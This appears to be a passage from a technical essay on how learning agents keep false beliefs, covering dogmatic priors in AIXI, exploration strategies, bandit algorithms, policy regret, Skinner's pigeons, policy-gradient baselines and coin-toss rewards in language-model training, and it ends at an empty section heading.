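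The belief about the river is two steps off the path because it concerns what happens if a witness lies, and there is no witness until someone else has committed a crime. Suppose that half of those who jump drown, whether guilty or innocent, that a witness loses 10 if the accusation fails, and that a witness gains 1 by accusing an enemy instead of the culprit. An honest witness then loses 5 on average, and a lying one loses 4. But a witness who thinks the innocent never drown expects to lose 9 by lying, and so tells the truth and forgoes the gain of 1, even though honesty doesn't make the accusation less likely to fail.

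A single lie would have an even chance of exposing the mistake, since the innocent man might drown. But there are few crimes to testify about, because young criminals who experiment discover that witnesses accuse them, and most stop. A witness who learned something from a first lie might therefore wait a very long time for a chance to use that knowledge. Infrequent opportunities can also prevent learning about the button. A learner with a d of 0.99 will make up to four tests if it can press in every round. If it reaches the button only once in 20 rounds, the next opportunity is weighted by 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, which is below 6/7, so it makes no tests.

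Fudenberg and Levine accept that if crimes occurred at a fixed rate, the superstition would break down as people became more patient, because witnesses would then find the test worthwhile. It survives in their model because the crimes are themselves mostly experiments, which take up a smaller share of life the longer people live. The model also excludes witnesses who can create their own opportunities for the test, such as a doctor who murders his wife and blames a one-armed man.

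Their theorem shows that the river belief can survive if people start out confident enough of it, not that it will. The result about lightning concerns the limit as d approaches 1. At any particular level of patience, a few unlucky learners may keep even a belief that is one step off the path, like the one in 16 who get stuck when d is 0.99. The argument is speculative as history, and Fudenberg and Levine describe their game as only loosely motivated by the Code.

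### Fear of disaster

Patience helps with the 50–0 belief because a wasted test loses only one round's reward. It does not help a learner that expects a test to ruin it for ever. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* for AIXI, an idealised agent introduced by Marcus Hutter that no real computer could run. AIXI gives some probability to every environment that a computer program could produce, updates by Bayes' rule, and chooses the actions with the highest expected discounted reward. It never rules out the truth, provided the truth is computable, so it avoids the problem of certainty from the previous section.

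Leike and Hutter take any computable rule of behaviour, such as "always press", and describe an environment that behaves exactly as the agent would otherwise expect while it follows the rule, but gives no reward ever again once the agent first breaks the rule. They call this outcome "hell", and they call a prior that assigns it a high enough probability a "dogmatic prior".

With rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 1, pressing the dead button earns about 0.45 a round and leaving it alone about 0.55. Suppose the agent gives hell a probability of 10/11, or about 91%, and spreads the rest over all the other possibilities. If it skips a press, it can expect at most

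10/11 × 0 + 1/11 × 1 ≈ 0.09

a round from then on, even if every other possibility is paradise. As long as it expects more than that from pressing, it presses. Hell and its rivals predict the same results for an agent that presses, so the equal-likelihood condition holds and the 91% never changes. Greater patience is no help, because the threatened loss lasts as long as the agent's interest in the future.

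An agent with a dogmatic prior can get stuck on any bandit arm whose average reward is above zero. It can even do worse than chance. Leike and Hutter describe a bit-prediction task in which random guessing would be right half the time, but the agent sticks to a rule that is right only a third of the time. It abandons the rule only if the future reward it expects falls close to zero.

They consider such priors unnatural, but there is still no agreed way to say which priors are natural. A decade later, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still used the dogmatic prior as its main example of how AIXI can fail. However, patience does work if the agent knows that its world is an MDP in which it can always get back to any state from any other, so that no mistake is permanent. Such an agent learns to act optimally if it looks further and further ahead as time goes on.

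### Forced exploration

Another remedy is to make the learner experiment whatever it believes. In the simplest version, called ε-greedy, it acts at random in a small share ε of rounds. Suppose this makes a believer in 50–0 skip 1% of its presses. A light during a skip refutes the belief. This takes 200 rounds on average, so the believer loses about 20 in total instead of 0.1 a round forever. If the button did work, the believer would lose 0.004 a round by skipping. Under the dogmatic prior, a single forced skip is enough, because the agent finds that it still receives rewards.

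More refined methods explore less as they learn. Thompson sampling picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts as if it were true, so a learner at even odds would skip about half its presses at first. In some problems, this method also leaves learning incomplete. A learner that explores on a simple schedule can miss rare facts. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, point out that if the chance of exploring in round t is 1/t, the agent may never learn about something that appears only once in every 2ᵗ rounds.

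A forced skip can disprove a false fear of hell, but it ruins the agent if hell is real. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls the simplest version of this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to permanently high reward and another to permanently low reward, and a learner without further information can't tell which is which. No method of exploration can guarantee a good result, because the first try determines all later reward.

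Cohen and colleagues proved a more general result about agents that are certain to eventually act optimally, given their situation, in every computable environment. Such an agent has to keep trying everything. If it gave up on some action after 50 attempts, it would fail in the possible world where the 51st attempt brings the greatest reward for ever. So for any event, including the agent's own destruction, either the event eventually happens or the agent loses any real opportunity to bring it about. The proof assumes that the true environment offers no way to get near-perfect reward for ever. The standard of optimality is also lenient, since a trapped agent counts as optimal if it does as well as any agent could from there.

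One of the three recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He didn't think it likely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could not settle the question and might be missing out on something enormous. Few people would call that a failure of learning, since testing a false belief in control can do more harm than keeping it.

Recent proposals try to let a learner gather evidence without the danger of exploring by itself. Plaut and colleagues designed an agent that asks a mentor what to do in unfamiliar situations and assumes that similar situations call for similar actions. They prove that its average performance approaches the mentor's while it asks for help less and less often, even when some errors are permanent. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) has no mentor but gives the learner a safe option of doing nothing, with a known payoff of 0. That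 would help a learner tempted to start pressing, but not one that fears what will happen if it stops, because to that learner doing nothing seems dangerous.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, deliberately give their agent a fear much like the one the dogmatic prior produces. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent thinks a very large loss is possible, so once it is used to good rewards, it avoids anything new. Mentors take over when its expectations fall too low, and also at random, with a probability that falls from 1 in 10 at round 1,000 to 1 in 100 at round 1,000,000. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, almost all the time. But if all its mentors press the button in every round, it will never learn from them what happens without a press.

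## What do bandit algorithms pay when their choices have no influence?

A standard bandit algorithm keeps trying both options and comparing their rewards, so it does not get stuck on the dead button as the believer in 50–0 does. It can still run into trouble when its choices have no influence. If the options give the same reward, it may settle into a pattern that looks like a learned preference. If it guards against an environment that might react to its choices, the precaution makes it perform worse even when the environment never reacts.

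### Options that pay the same

Suppose for now that pressing the button carries no penalty. Pressing it and not pressing it are then two arms that each give a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise.

The algorithm UCB, short for "upper confidence bound", begins by playing each arm once. From then on it gives each arm a score in every round and plays the arm with the higher one:

score = average reward so far + √(ρ ln t / N),

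where t is the number of rounds so far, N is the number of times it has played that arm, and ρ controls how much it explores (2 in the standard version). The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose UCB has pressed 900 times in 1,000 rounds and held back 100 times. The bonus is 0.12 for pressing and 0.37 for holding back, so UCB will go on neglecting the second arm only if its average reward is 0.25 lower. For 100 coin tosses that is about five standard errors, so UCB soon returns to the neglected arm and the split moves back towards half.

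Thompson sampling counts each arm's successes S and failures F. In each round it draws a random number for each arm from a beta distribution with parameters S + 1 and F + 1, plays the arm with the larger number, and adds the result to that arm's counts. The draws for a rarely played arm vary widely, so the algorithm still plays that arm occasionally, but it does not give the arm a bonus that grows while it goes unplayed.

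In *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms*, Kalvit and Zeevi (2021) ran UCB and Thompson sampling 20,000 times each on two identical arms, with 10,000 rounds per run. UCB usually gave each arm about half the rounds, while Thompson sampling could give an arm anywhere from almost none to almost all of them. They also proved that each arm's share under UCB converges to one half as the number of rounds grows. The convergence is very slow, which may be why a folk conjecture held that the split never settles. Kalvit and Zeevi's *From Finite to Countable-Armed Bandits* disproved that conjecture.

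For Thompson sampling they proved what happens at two extremes. If both arms always pay 0, the split tends to one half. If both always pay 1, every possible split is equally likely, however long the algorithm runs. To see why, suppose it has played the arms n₁ and n₂ times without a failure. The draw for arm 1 then behaves like the largest of n₁ + 1 random numbers between 0 and 1, and the draw for arm 2 like the largest of n₂ + 1. The largest of all these numbers is equally likely to be any one of them, so the algorithm plays arm 1 with probability

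(n₁ + 1) / (n₁ + n₂ + 2).

The more often the algorithm has played an arm, the more likely it is to play that arm again, so chance differences in the first few rounds tend to last. After 1,000 rounds, there is about a one-in-five chance that one arm has had more than 90% of the plays. When both arms always fail, n₂ + 1 replaces n₁ + 1 at the top of the fraction, and the algorithm is more likely to play the arm it has played less.

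A light that comes on half the time lies between these extremes. Kalvit and Zeevi have no theorem for it, but in their simulations the splits spread out quickly as the average reward rises above 0. Han (2026), in *Thompson sampling*, proved a general result for a version of the algorithm that uses normal distributions. If several arms tie for best, their shares of the rounds stay random for ever. An arm's number of plays becomes predictable only if it is worse than the best or is the only best one.

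### Mistaking the split for a preference

None of this affects regret, because both arms give an average reward of 0.5. A learner that presses 950 times in 1,000 rounds does as well as one that presses 50 times. But someone who sees 950 presses in the log could easily conclude that the algorithm has learned that pressing works. Kalvit and Zeevi call the problem "incomplete learning", since the algorithm has not learned that the arms are equal. It could matter in a trial of two equally good vaccines, or on a website that assigns tasks to equally able workers, where one worker might get nearly all the tasks.

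The average rewards can mislead too. An arm that starts with bad luck gets fewer plays, so its low average tends to survive, while an arm that starts with good luck gets more plays, which correct its high average. (This is a mild relative of the self-confirming belief.) With two tied arms, Han's simulations put the error in an arm's average between −2.57 and 1.90 standard errors 95% of the time, instead of the textbook −1.96 and 1.96. Judging by those figures, an ordinary 95% confidence interval would miss the true average nearly 10% of the time. A correct interval has to reach further above the estimate than below it. (Han's printed formula has this the wrong way round.)

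*Stable Thompson Sampling* (2025) proposes making the random draws more variable so that neglected arms are played more often. According to Han, the drawback is that worse arms are also played more often. *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (2026) looks for a modification that keeps regret low and makes the number of plays predictable.

Not every variant of UCB splits its choices predictably. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (Guo and Xu, 2026) studies LinUCB, which receives information about its situation before each choice and assumes that rewards depend linearly on that information. When that assumption is wrong, the algorithm's behaviour may never settle, and the usual confidence intervals fail. Guo and Xu instead weight each observation by the inverse of the probability with which the algorithm chose that action. This gives valid intervals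 if those probabilities settle, which is more likely when the algorithm shifts its choices gradually than when it always picks the highest-scoring option.

### Adding a small cost

If each press costs something, one arm is better and regret is no longer zero. For UCB, Kalvit and Zeevi give an equation for the share λ of rounds that goes to the better arm. With a difference of Δ between the arms and n rounds, it is

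1/√(1 − λ) − 1/√λ = Δ √(n / (ρ ln n)).

The equation is exact only in the limit, so the figures below, which use ρ = 2, are approximate.

| Cost of a press | Rounds | Presses | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 500 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 497 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 249 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 36 | 18 |
| 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 2,494 | 249 |

A cost of 0.001 hardly changes the split, because 1,000 rounds are far too few to detect it. An even split therefore shows only that any difference between the arms is too small to have mattered much yet. The loss is greatest for intermediate costs, which are hard to detect but large enough to matter. The worst possible loss over 1,000 rounds is about 27, so the button's cost of 0.1 is close to the worst case for UCB.

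Thompson sampling becomes predictable once pressing the button lowers the reward. Han shows that it plays a worse arm about 2σ² ln T / Δ² times in T rounds, where σ is the typical variation in a single reward and Δ is the difference in average reward between that arm and the best one. For the button, σ is 0.5 and Δ is 0.1, so Thompson sampling presses about 690 times in a million rounds and loses about 69 in reward, compared with 100,000 for a learner that always presses.

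### Guarding against reactions

So far, the learner's past choices have had no effect on what it earns later. A learner that suspects otherwise should aim for low policy regret, which Arora and colleagues define, in terms of losses between 0 and 1, as

E[f₁(X₁) + f₂(X₁, X₂) + … + f_T(X₁, …, X_T)] − min over y of [f₁(y) + f₂(y, y) + … + f_T(y, …, y)],

where X_t is the learner's action in round t and y is any fixed action. The second part is what the learner would have lost if it had played y from the start and the opponent had reacted to that. Ordinary regret instead supposes that the opponent reacts to what the learner really did, while the learner secretly plays y.

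*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which policy regret and ordinary regret differ. If the learner took the same action in the last two rounds, it earns ½ for repeating that action and 1 for switching. If its last two actions differed, it earns 0. Every 1 is followed by a 0, so no learner can average more than ½, and one that never switches does as well as possible and has zero policy regret. Its ordinary regret still grows by ½ per round, because ordinary regret treats its past actions as fixed, and given those actions, switching would have earned 1 in any round.

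No algorithm can keep policy regret low against every opponent. Arora and colleagues prove this with an opponent that remembers the learner's first action. Suppose the learner has probability p of starting with action y. If it does, the opponent sets every later loss to 1, and otherwise to 0. The learner loses about pT on average, while a learner that always played some other action would have lost nothing. With two actions, one must have a probability of at least ½, so the opponent can choose that one as y and make policy regret at least about T/2. Ordinary regret is zero, since no choice after the first round makes any difference. As with the fear of hell in the previous section, a mistake can be permanent.

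### Holding each action for a while

The learner can do better if the opponent's memory is limited, so that each loss depends only on the current action and the previous m actions. Arora and colleagues adapt any ordinary bandit algorithm to this case by what they call mini-batching. They divide the T rounds into blocks of τ rounds, with τ larger than m. The algorithm picks an action at the start of each block, the learner repeats it throughout the block, and the algorithm then receives the block's average loss as if it had played a single round. In the first m rounds of a block, the losses may still depend on actions from the previous block. After that, they depend only on the current action, so they are the same as if the learner had played that action all along.

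If the original algorithm has regret R(J) over J rounds, the policy regret is at most

τ × R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

The first term is the regret of an algorithm that makes only T/τ choices, each counting for τ rounds. The second term covers the m unsettled rounds in each of the T/τ blocks, and the third covers an incomplete block at the end. Good bandit algorithms have regret of about √J over J choices against an oblivious opponent, so the first term is about √(Tτ). Longer blocks increase this term and reduce the second. For a fixed m, the two terms are about equal when τ is about T^(1/3), and each is then about T^(2/3).

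Over a million rounds, that means blocks of 100 rounds and a policy regret of about 10,000, ignoring constants, compared with 1,000 for an algorithm designed for an oblivious opponent. With the constants that Arora and colleagues give for EXP3, a standard algorithm for such opponents, the guarantees for two arms and m = 1 are about 43,000 with blocks and 3,100 without.

If the opponent is in fact oblivious, the second term disappears, but the first remains.

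| Block length | Bound if the opponent is oblivious | Extra if it remembers one round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | no guarantee |
| 10 | 3,200 | 100,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 32,000 | 1,000 |

A learner that uses blocks of 100 to guard against a reaction that never comes is much like one that keeps pressing a dead button. The method never checks whether the opponent reacts, so no evidence will shorten the blocks. Suppose the learner assigns probability q to an opponent that remembers one round, and otherwise expects an oblivious one. Its expected bound, √(Tτ) + qT/τ, is lowest when τ = (2q√T)^(2/3). Even if q is only 1%, the learner should use blocks of about seven rounds, which raises its bound against an oblivious opponent from 1,000 to about 2,600.

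These guarantees are for the worst case. An oblivious opponent can make the slower learning increase regret by keeping its losses constant within each block, so that the learner in effect plays 10,000 rounds with losses 100 times as large. A light that comes on at random varies within a block, so its average over 100 rounds is much more informative than a single flash. *An Algorithm for Stochastic and Adversarial Bandits with Switching Costs* (2021) notes that when each arm has a fixed average, a penalty for switching arms does not change the worst-case growth rate of regret.

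### Is the price necessary?

Arora and colleagues did not know whether a better method could avoid the T^(2/3) rate. In *Bandits with Switching Costs*, Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013) proved that no method can improve on that rate by more than logarithmic factors. Their opponent fixes its losses in advance and reacts only by adding a loss of 1 each time the learner changes action.

In this construction, all arms share a level of loss that drifts at random, and one arm's loss is always lower by a small amount ε. A learner that stays on one arm can't tell whether it has the better one, because it never sees the shared level by itself. It gets evidence only by switching arms and looking for a jump of ε amid the drift.

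The drift needs careful design. If the level were independent from round to round, the learner could stay on each arm for a long time and compare averages. If it were an ordinary random walk, it would wander outside the permitted range of 0 to 1. Dekel and colleagues therefore build each round's level by adding noise to the level of an earlier round. To find the earlier round, they change the last 1 in the current round's binary number to 0, so round 180, for example, builds on round 176. Each change of arms then reveals very little, and the learner needs about 1/ε² changes to identify the better arm. It loses about 1/ε² if it makes those changes and about εT if it doesn't. The opponent sets ε to T^(−1/3), which makes these two losses equal. Over a million rounds, ε is 0.01 and the learner loses about 10,000 either way, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

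The theorem describes how fast the loss grows, but the loss it strictly guarantees for two arms and a million rounds is only about 6. *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (Gan, 2026) has since established the exact growth rate for this kind of opponent. For a fixed number of arms it is (T/ln T)^(2/3), slightly lower than simple blocks achieve. Gan's algorithm changes arms at random moments within each block, at most four times, and gives more weight to what it observes just before and after a change. At a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000, and the logarithm would reduce this to about 1,700 if the constants were the same, but Gan's theorem does not specify them.

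Regret also depends on which losses the learner can observe. In *The Price of Partial Information with Switching Costs*, Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues (2026) explain that penalties for switching make information harder to gather, since a bandit learner can compare two actions only by switching between them. They prove that regret still grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors, if and only if every pair of actions includes one that reveals the losses of both. Suppose one action reveals both losses and the other reveals nothing. Their learner stays on the uninformative action by default, occasionally tries the informative one, and keeps playing it only as long as it has been the better of the two since the trial began. Each trial therefore adds at most 1 to the learner's losses, plus the penalty for two switches.

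More general reactions are harder to deal with. In *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*, Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013) let losses drift without a fixed limit. They found that an opponent with bounded memory can then force regret of order T^(2/3), even when the learner sees every action's loss.

A learner that guards against only a particular kind of reaction can have lower regret. Malik, Li and Singh (2022), in *Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits*, assume that an action's average loss depends only on how often the learner has used it in the last m rounds, as when people tire of an advertisement. Their algorithm has a policy regret of about mK√T with K actions, ignoring logarithmic factors. Policy regret can also be low when the opponent is itself a cautious learner. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues showed that if both players use algorithms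 such as EXP3, which change their behaviour only gradually, low ordinary regret implies low policy regret. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) applies the idea of settling to a richer setting, where an opponent responds to the learner's last m strategies and its response becomes fixed once the learner has kept the same strategy for m episodes.

### Can one algorithm do both?

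Ideally, a learner's regret would grow as √T if its opponent turned out to be oblivious and as T^(2/3) if not. It can't achieve this just by running an algorithm with √T regret. Dekel and colleagues prove that if an algorithm guarantees regret of about T^α when changing actions adds no loss, some sequence of losses will make it change actions about T^(2(1−α)) times. For EXP3, α is ½, so the number of changes can be close to T. If each change added 1 to the loss, the learner would then lose almost as much as it possibly could.

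That result does not rule out an algorithm that starts fast, checks for signs of a reaction and lengthens its blocks when it finds them. But the opponent might begin to react at any time, perhaps only to behaviour that the algorithm seldom tries. Whether such an algorithm could achieve both rates seems to be an open question. The algorithm in *An Algorithm for Stochastic and Adversarial Bandits with Switching Costs* adapts to whether the losses are steady or arbitrary, not to whether the opponent reacts.

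A learner may not need to know for certain that its opponent is oblivious. If each change of action adds λ to the loss, the lower bound on regret for K arms over T rounds is about (λK)^(1/3) T^(2/3) + √(KT). The first term is larger only when λ exceeds √(K/T), which is about 0.0014 for two arms and a million rounds. Below that level, the lower bound gives no reason to expect the switching penalty to change the √T rate.

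## How do reinforcement learners come to repeat useless actions?

In 1948 the psychologist B. F. Skinner described how eight hungry pigeons behaved in a cage where a food hopper appeared for a few seconds at regular intervals, whatever the bird was doing. Six of the eight developed habits so distinct that two observers could agree on when they occurred. One bird turned anticlockwise two or three times between feedings, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads and bodies from side to side.

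Skinner attributed these useless actions to accidental reinforcement. If a bird happens to be turning when food arrives, the food makes it turn more often. The bird is then more likely to be turning at the next delivery, which strengthens the habit again. After Skinner disconnected the feeder, one bird repeated its movement more than 10,000 times before it stopped.

In 1971, John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag repeated Skinner's experiment and explained the results differently. They recorded what their pigeons did throughout each interval between feedings. The birds did various things just after a feeding, but nearly all of them pecked as the next one approached. If coincidences had shaped the habits, different birds should have ended up with different ones. Early in training, the birds usually had their heads in the feeder opening when the food arrived, so coincidence should have strengthened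 that habit, but pecking replaced it. Staddon and Simmelhag concluded that expecting food makes pigeons do what they already tend to do around food. If they are right, much of what Skinner saw is weak evidence about whether the birds believed their movements caused the food to arrive.

### Random steps that add up

A computer program has no inborn tendency to peck, and we can read its learning rule, so we can work out whether accidental reinforcement happens in it.

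Many reinforcement learners adjust a policy, meaning the probabilities with which they choose their actions. For the button, let p be the probability of pressing, and write it as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)),

where θ is a number that training changes. At θ = 0 the learner presses half the time, and at θ = 4.6 it presses 99% of the time. The simplest policy-gradient rule changes θ after each round by

α × (R − b) × (slope of log π(a)),

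where α is the step size, R is the reward, b is a reference level called the baseline, and π(a) is the probability the policy gave to the action it took. The slope, taken with respect to θ, is 1 − p after a press and −p after a round without one. A reward above the baseline therefore makes the action just taken more likely, and a reward below it makes that action less likely.

Suppose that pressing is free and does nothing, so R has the same average whatever the learner does. The expected change in θ is then

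α × (average R − b) × [p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p] = 0.

The rule gives the learner no systematic push towards either action, but individual updates still change θ. The average squared change is α² × (average of (R − b)²) × p(1 − p), so θ takes a random walk with no tendency to return to the middle.

With α = 0.5, b = 0.5 and a light that comes on half the time, the learner takes about 380 rounds on average to reach a 90% preference for one of the two actions, and about 3,800 to reach 99%. These figures are approximate because they treat the walk as continuous. The learner is equally likely to come to prefer pressing or not pressing. Thompson sampling produces similarly lopsided splits between identical arms, but through a different mechanism. Under this rule the preference is never permanent, since a walk like this eventually returns to the middle. But its steps shrink as p approaches 0 or 1, so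 the learner spends most of its time near one extreme or the other.

This drift loses nothing while pressing is free. Suppose that a press starts to cost 0.1 when the learner has already drifted to pressing 99% of the time. The rule now has a systematic push, and it is in the right direction:

−0.1 × α × p(1 − p).

At even odds this would lower θ by 0.0125 a round, but at 99% it lowers θ by only 0.0005. If we ignore the noise, the learner needs about 2,200 rounds to get back to even odds and loses about 200 units of reward on the way. A learner that was at even odds when the penalty began would avoid that loss. The delay occurs because a learner that presses 99% of the time sees what happens without a press in only one round in a hundred.

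### Committing early and second-guessing

The baseline b cancels out of the expected change, so textbooks usually present it as a way to reduce noise. It also decides which outcomes change the learner's behaviour. For the free button, where R is 1 with a light and 0 without:

| Baseline | Effect of a light on the action just taken | Effect of darkness on it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | more likely | none |
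| 0.5 | more likely | less likely |
| 1 | none | less likely |

Baselines of 0 and 1 produce equally noisy changes. But with a baseline of 0, every change makes the learner more likely to repeat the action it just took, while with a baseline of 1, every change makes it less likely to. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) calls the first behaviour "committal" and the second "non-committal".

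Chung and colleagues mainly studied the natural policy gradient, a variant that divides each step by the probability of the action taken. For two actions, a press changes θ by α(R − b)/p, so steps no longer shrink as the learner becomes certain. In one test, the better of two arms always paid 1, the worse always paid 0, and the baseline was −1. The worse arm's reward was still above the baseline, so each pull of that arm made another more likely. Out of 100 simulated learners, 5, 14 or 22 ended up on the worse arm, depending on the step size. They also proved that with any negative baseline, such a learner has some chance of choosing the worse arm forever.

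The argument does not require the arms to differ, so it also applies to the dead button. With a baseline of 0, every light that follows a press adds at least α to θ. The odds in favour of pressing then grow so fast that the learner may never try the alternative again. The chance of getting locked in this way is at least some fixed minimum from any value of θ, so it eventually happens. A baseline of 0.5 prevents this, because darkness after a press pushes θ down about as often as a light pushes it up.

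Even the baseline that minimises noise in the updates can leave a learner stuck on an inferior action. With three arms paying 1, 0.7 and 0, Chung and colleagues started their learners with a strong preference for the worst arm. With the noise-minimising baseline, some of 15 runs settled on the arm paying 0.7. When they raised the baseline by ½, which made the updates noisier, all 15 found the best arm. Using the learner's own average reward as the baseline also worked, though sometimes slowly. Mei and colleagues later proved, in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2022), that this baseline leads the natural policy gradient to the best action. They argue that it helps mainly by making the updates less aggressive.

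Another remedy is to make the learner keep trying every action often enough, which Chung and colleagues show is sufficient for it to find the best one. This breaks the cycle in which a bad update leads to worse choices, which lead to more bad updates. But when all actions are equally good, there is no best one, so we can't use this kind of proof to predict how a learner will behave with a button that does nothing.

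### A walk to the corner

Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019), in *"Superstition" in the Network*, found a harmful habit in networks that had learned to play Invest, a simple video game. The player gives points to a banker and later gets more back. The green banker, for example, takes 3 points and returns 5 after 30 time steps. The networks learned by A2C, a policy-gradient method with a learned baseline.

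All five networks learned to invest with the green banker, run to a corner on the far right, wait there for the payment, and run back to invest again. Some always used the top corner and others the bottom one. The trip doesn't affect the payment, and it wastes time because a player who stayed beside the banker could reinvest sooner. The networks also ignored the other two bankers, one of whom turned 7 points into 15. They averaged about 70 points, while one planning program that could simulate the game's future averaged 190.

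Bontrager and colleagues suggest that a network happened to wander off after investing and was in the corner when the payment arrived, much as one of Skinner's birds might have been turning when the food came. Changing the investment would have lost the network the payment, but little in the training discouraged the trip to the corner.

They also noticed that the run to the corner takes about as long as the reward takes to arrive, so the network may be using its position as a clock to predict when the reward is due. This would be useful even if the run didn't cause the reward, so the habit might not be a false belief in control. They did not try changing the reward delay or blocking the corner, either of which would help to separate the two explanations.

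### Rewarding a language model by coin toss

Language models learn by similar rules but start with far more habits than a game-playing network. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token counts as an action. To improve a model at mathematics, developers often have it write several answers to each problem and use a program to reward those with the correct result. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

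In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the checking program with a coin toss to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and each answer received a reward of 1 with probability ½ and 0 otherwise, so nothing the model wrote could influence its reward. They then tested it on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, where it had scored 49.4% before training. For comparison, they trained copies of the model on other rewards.

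| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Winning a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss produced nearly three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Reward probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and even 0.001 also worked, though at different speeds. A probability of 0 changed nothing, as expected, because then every answer gets the same reward.

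Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models mostly failed to improve or got worse when trained with rewards unrelated to correctness. Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a harder competition whose questions appeared after the models' release.

The training method was GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization. For each problem it compares every answer's reward with the rewards of the whole group:

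Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

Aᵢ, the advantage of answer i, plays the role of R − b in the simpler rule. If 8 of the 16 answers win the toss, they each get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. GRPO then adjusts the model to increase the average, over all tokens, of

min(ρ × Aᵢ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ),

where ρ is the token's new probability divided by its old one. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the limits with the nearest limit. With ε = 0.2, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2.

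Shao and colleagues point out that the coin toss penalises as many correct answers as it rewards, so it can't work simply because Qwen is right about half the time. Without the clip, the expected change is zero, as it is for the dead button.

Training did change how the model worked. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to guess the output. Answers with code were right 61% of the time, much more often than answers without it. Training with coin-toss rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. Forcing the model to begin each answer with a sentence proposing to use Python raised its score to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence cut a Llama model's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. So a habit that is useless for earning the reward can still help on the test, if the model is already good at it.

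This is closer to Staddon and Simmelhag's explanation of the pigeons than to Skinner's, since the training seems to bring out behaviour that was already present.

### Can clipping turn noise into a push?

Random drift could explain why a model's habits change, but not why they improve in run after run. Shao and colleagues suggested that clipping pushes the changes in a consistent direction.

Suppose earlier updates have raised a token's probability by more than 20%. Rewarded answers no longer push it higher, because the clipped objective is flat there, but penalised answers still push it down. Since rewards and penalties are equally likely, the net push is downwards. Similarly, when a token's probability has fallen by more than 20%, the net push is upwards.

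The clip tends to favour what the model already does often, because its limits affect common and rare tokens differently. A token with a probability of 85% can never reach its upper limit, which would be 102%, so the clip can only push it up. A token with a probability of 2% can reach both of its limits, 2.4% and 1.6%. Qwen2.5-Math often writes code, which works well for it. One of the OLMo models writes code in 98% of its answers but is right only 21% of the time when it does, compared with 40% when it doesn't, so the same push would harm that model.

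Shao and colleagues tested the idea by training without clipping, and the average gain across several runs disappeared. However, the runs in which they switched the clip off varied enormously, and some reached high scores. They also prevented clipping by changing the batch sizes, but the model then received only an eighth as many updates, which could itself explain the lack of improvement. They first called the idea a conjecture, but their revised abstract from February 2026 presents the clipping bias as something they have shown.

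Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, got nearly the opposite result with the same model and similar settings. Their runs without clipping often improved, while runs with clipping could get worse. Clipping affected only about one token in a thousand. They calculated that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and concluded that clipping provides no meaningful signal for learning.

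The calculation is weaker evidence than the experiments. Under random rewards, the ordinary part of each update averages out to zero, but the clip pushes in a consistent direction if Shao and colleagues are right. A consistent push adds up in proportion to the number of updates, while independent noise grows only with the square root of that number, so a push one-seventeenth the size of the noise would catch up with it after about 17², or 290, updates. In the experiments, both groups saw at least some runs improve without clipping, so clipping can't be necessary for the gains.

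Clipping did clearly affect how varied the model's answers were. Chen and colleagues measured this by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many answers and low when it concentrates on a few. Under random rewards, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. For a choice between two actions, they calculated that random rewards without clipping lower the expected entropy when the more likely action has a probability below about 82%, and raise it when the probability is higher. But accuracy improved in some runs with rising entropy and in some with falling entropy. Concentrating on fewer answers helps only if those answers are right, and when they trained Qwen on harder competition problems, its accuracy fluctuated without much improvement.

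Chen and colleagues offer another explanation, that misplaced rewards do less harm to stronger models. If n of 16 answers are correct, accurate rewards would give the correct answers a combined gain of n(16 − n)/16 relative to the group average. Chen and colleagues show that assigning rewards by coin toss reduces this gain by n(16 − n)/16 on average, which is 4 when half the answers are correct and 1.75 when 14 are, and they infer that a strong model loses less. But the average loss equals the entire gain, so coin tosses leave correct answers with no average advantage in either a strong or a weak model. The loss is also 1.75 when only 2 answers are correct. The formula may help explain why training is steadier for a model that is usually right than for one that is right half the time, but it does not explain why either should improve.

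### Remembered problems

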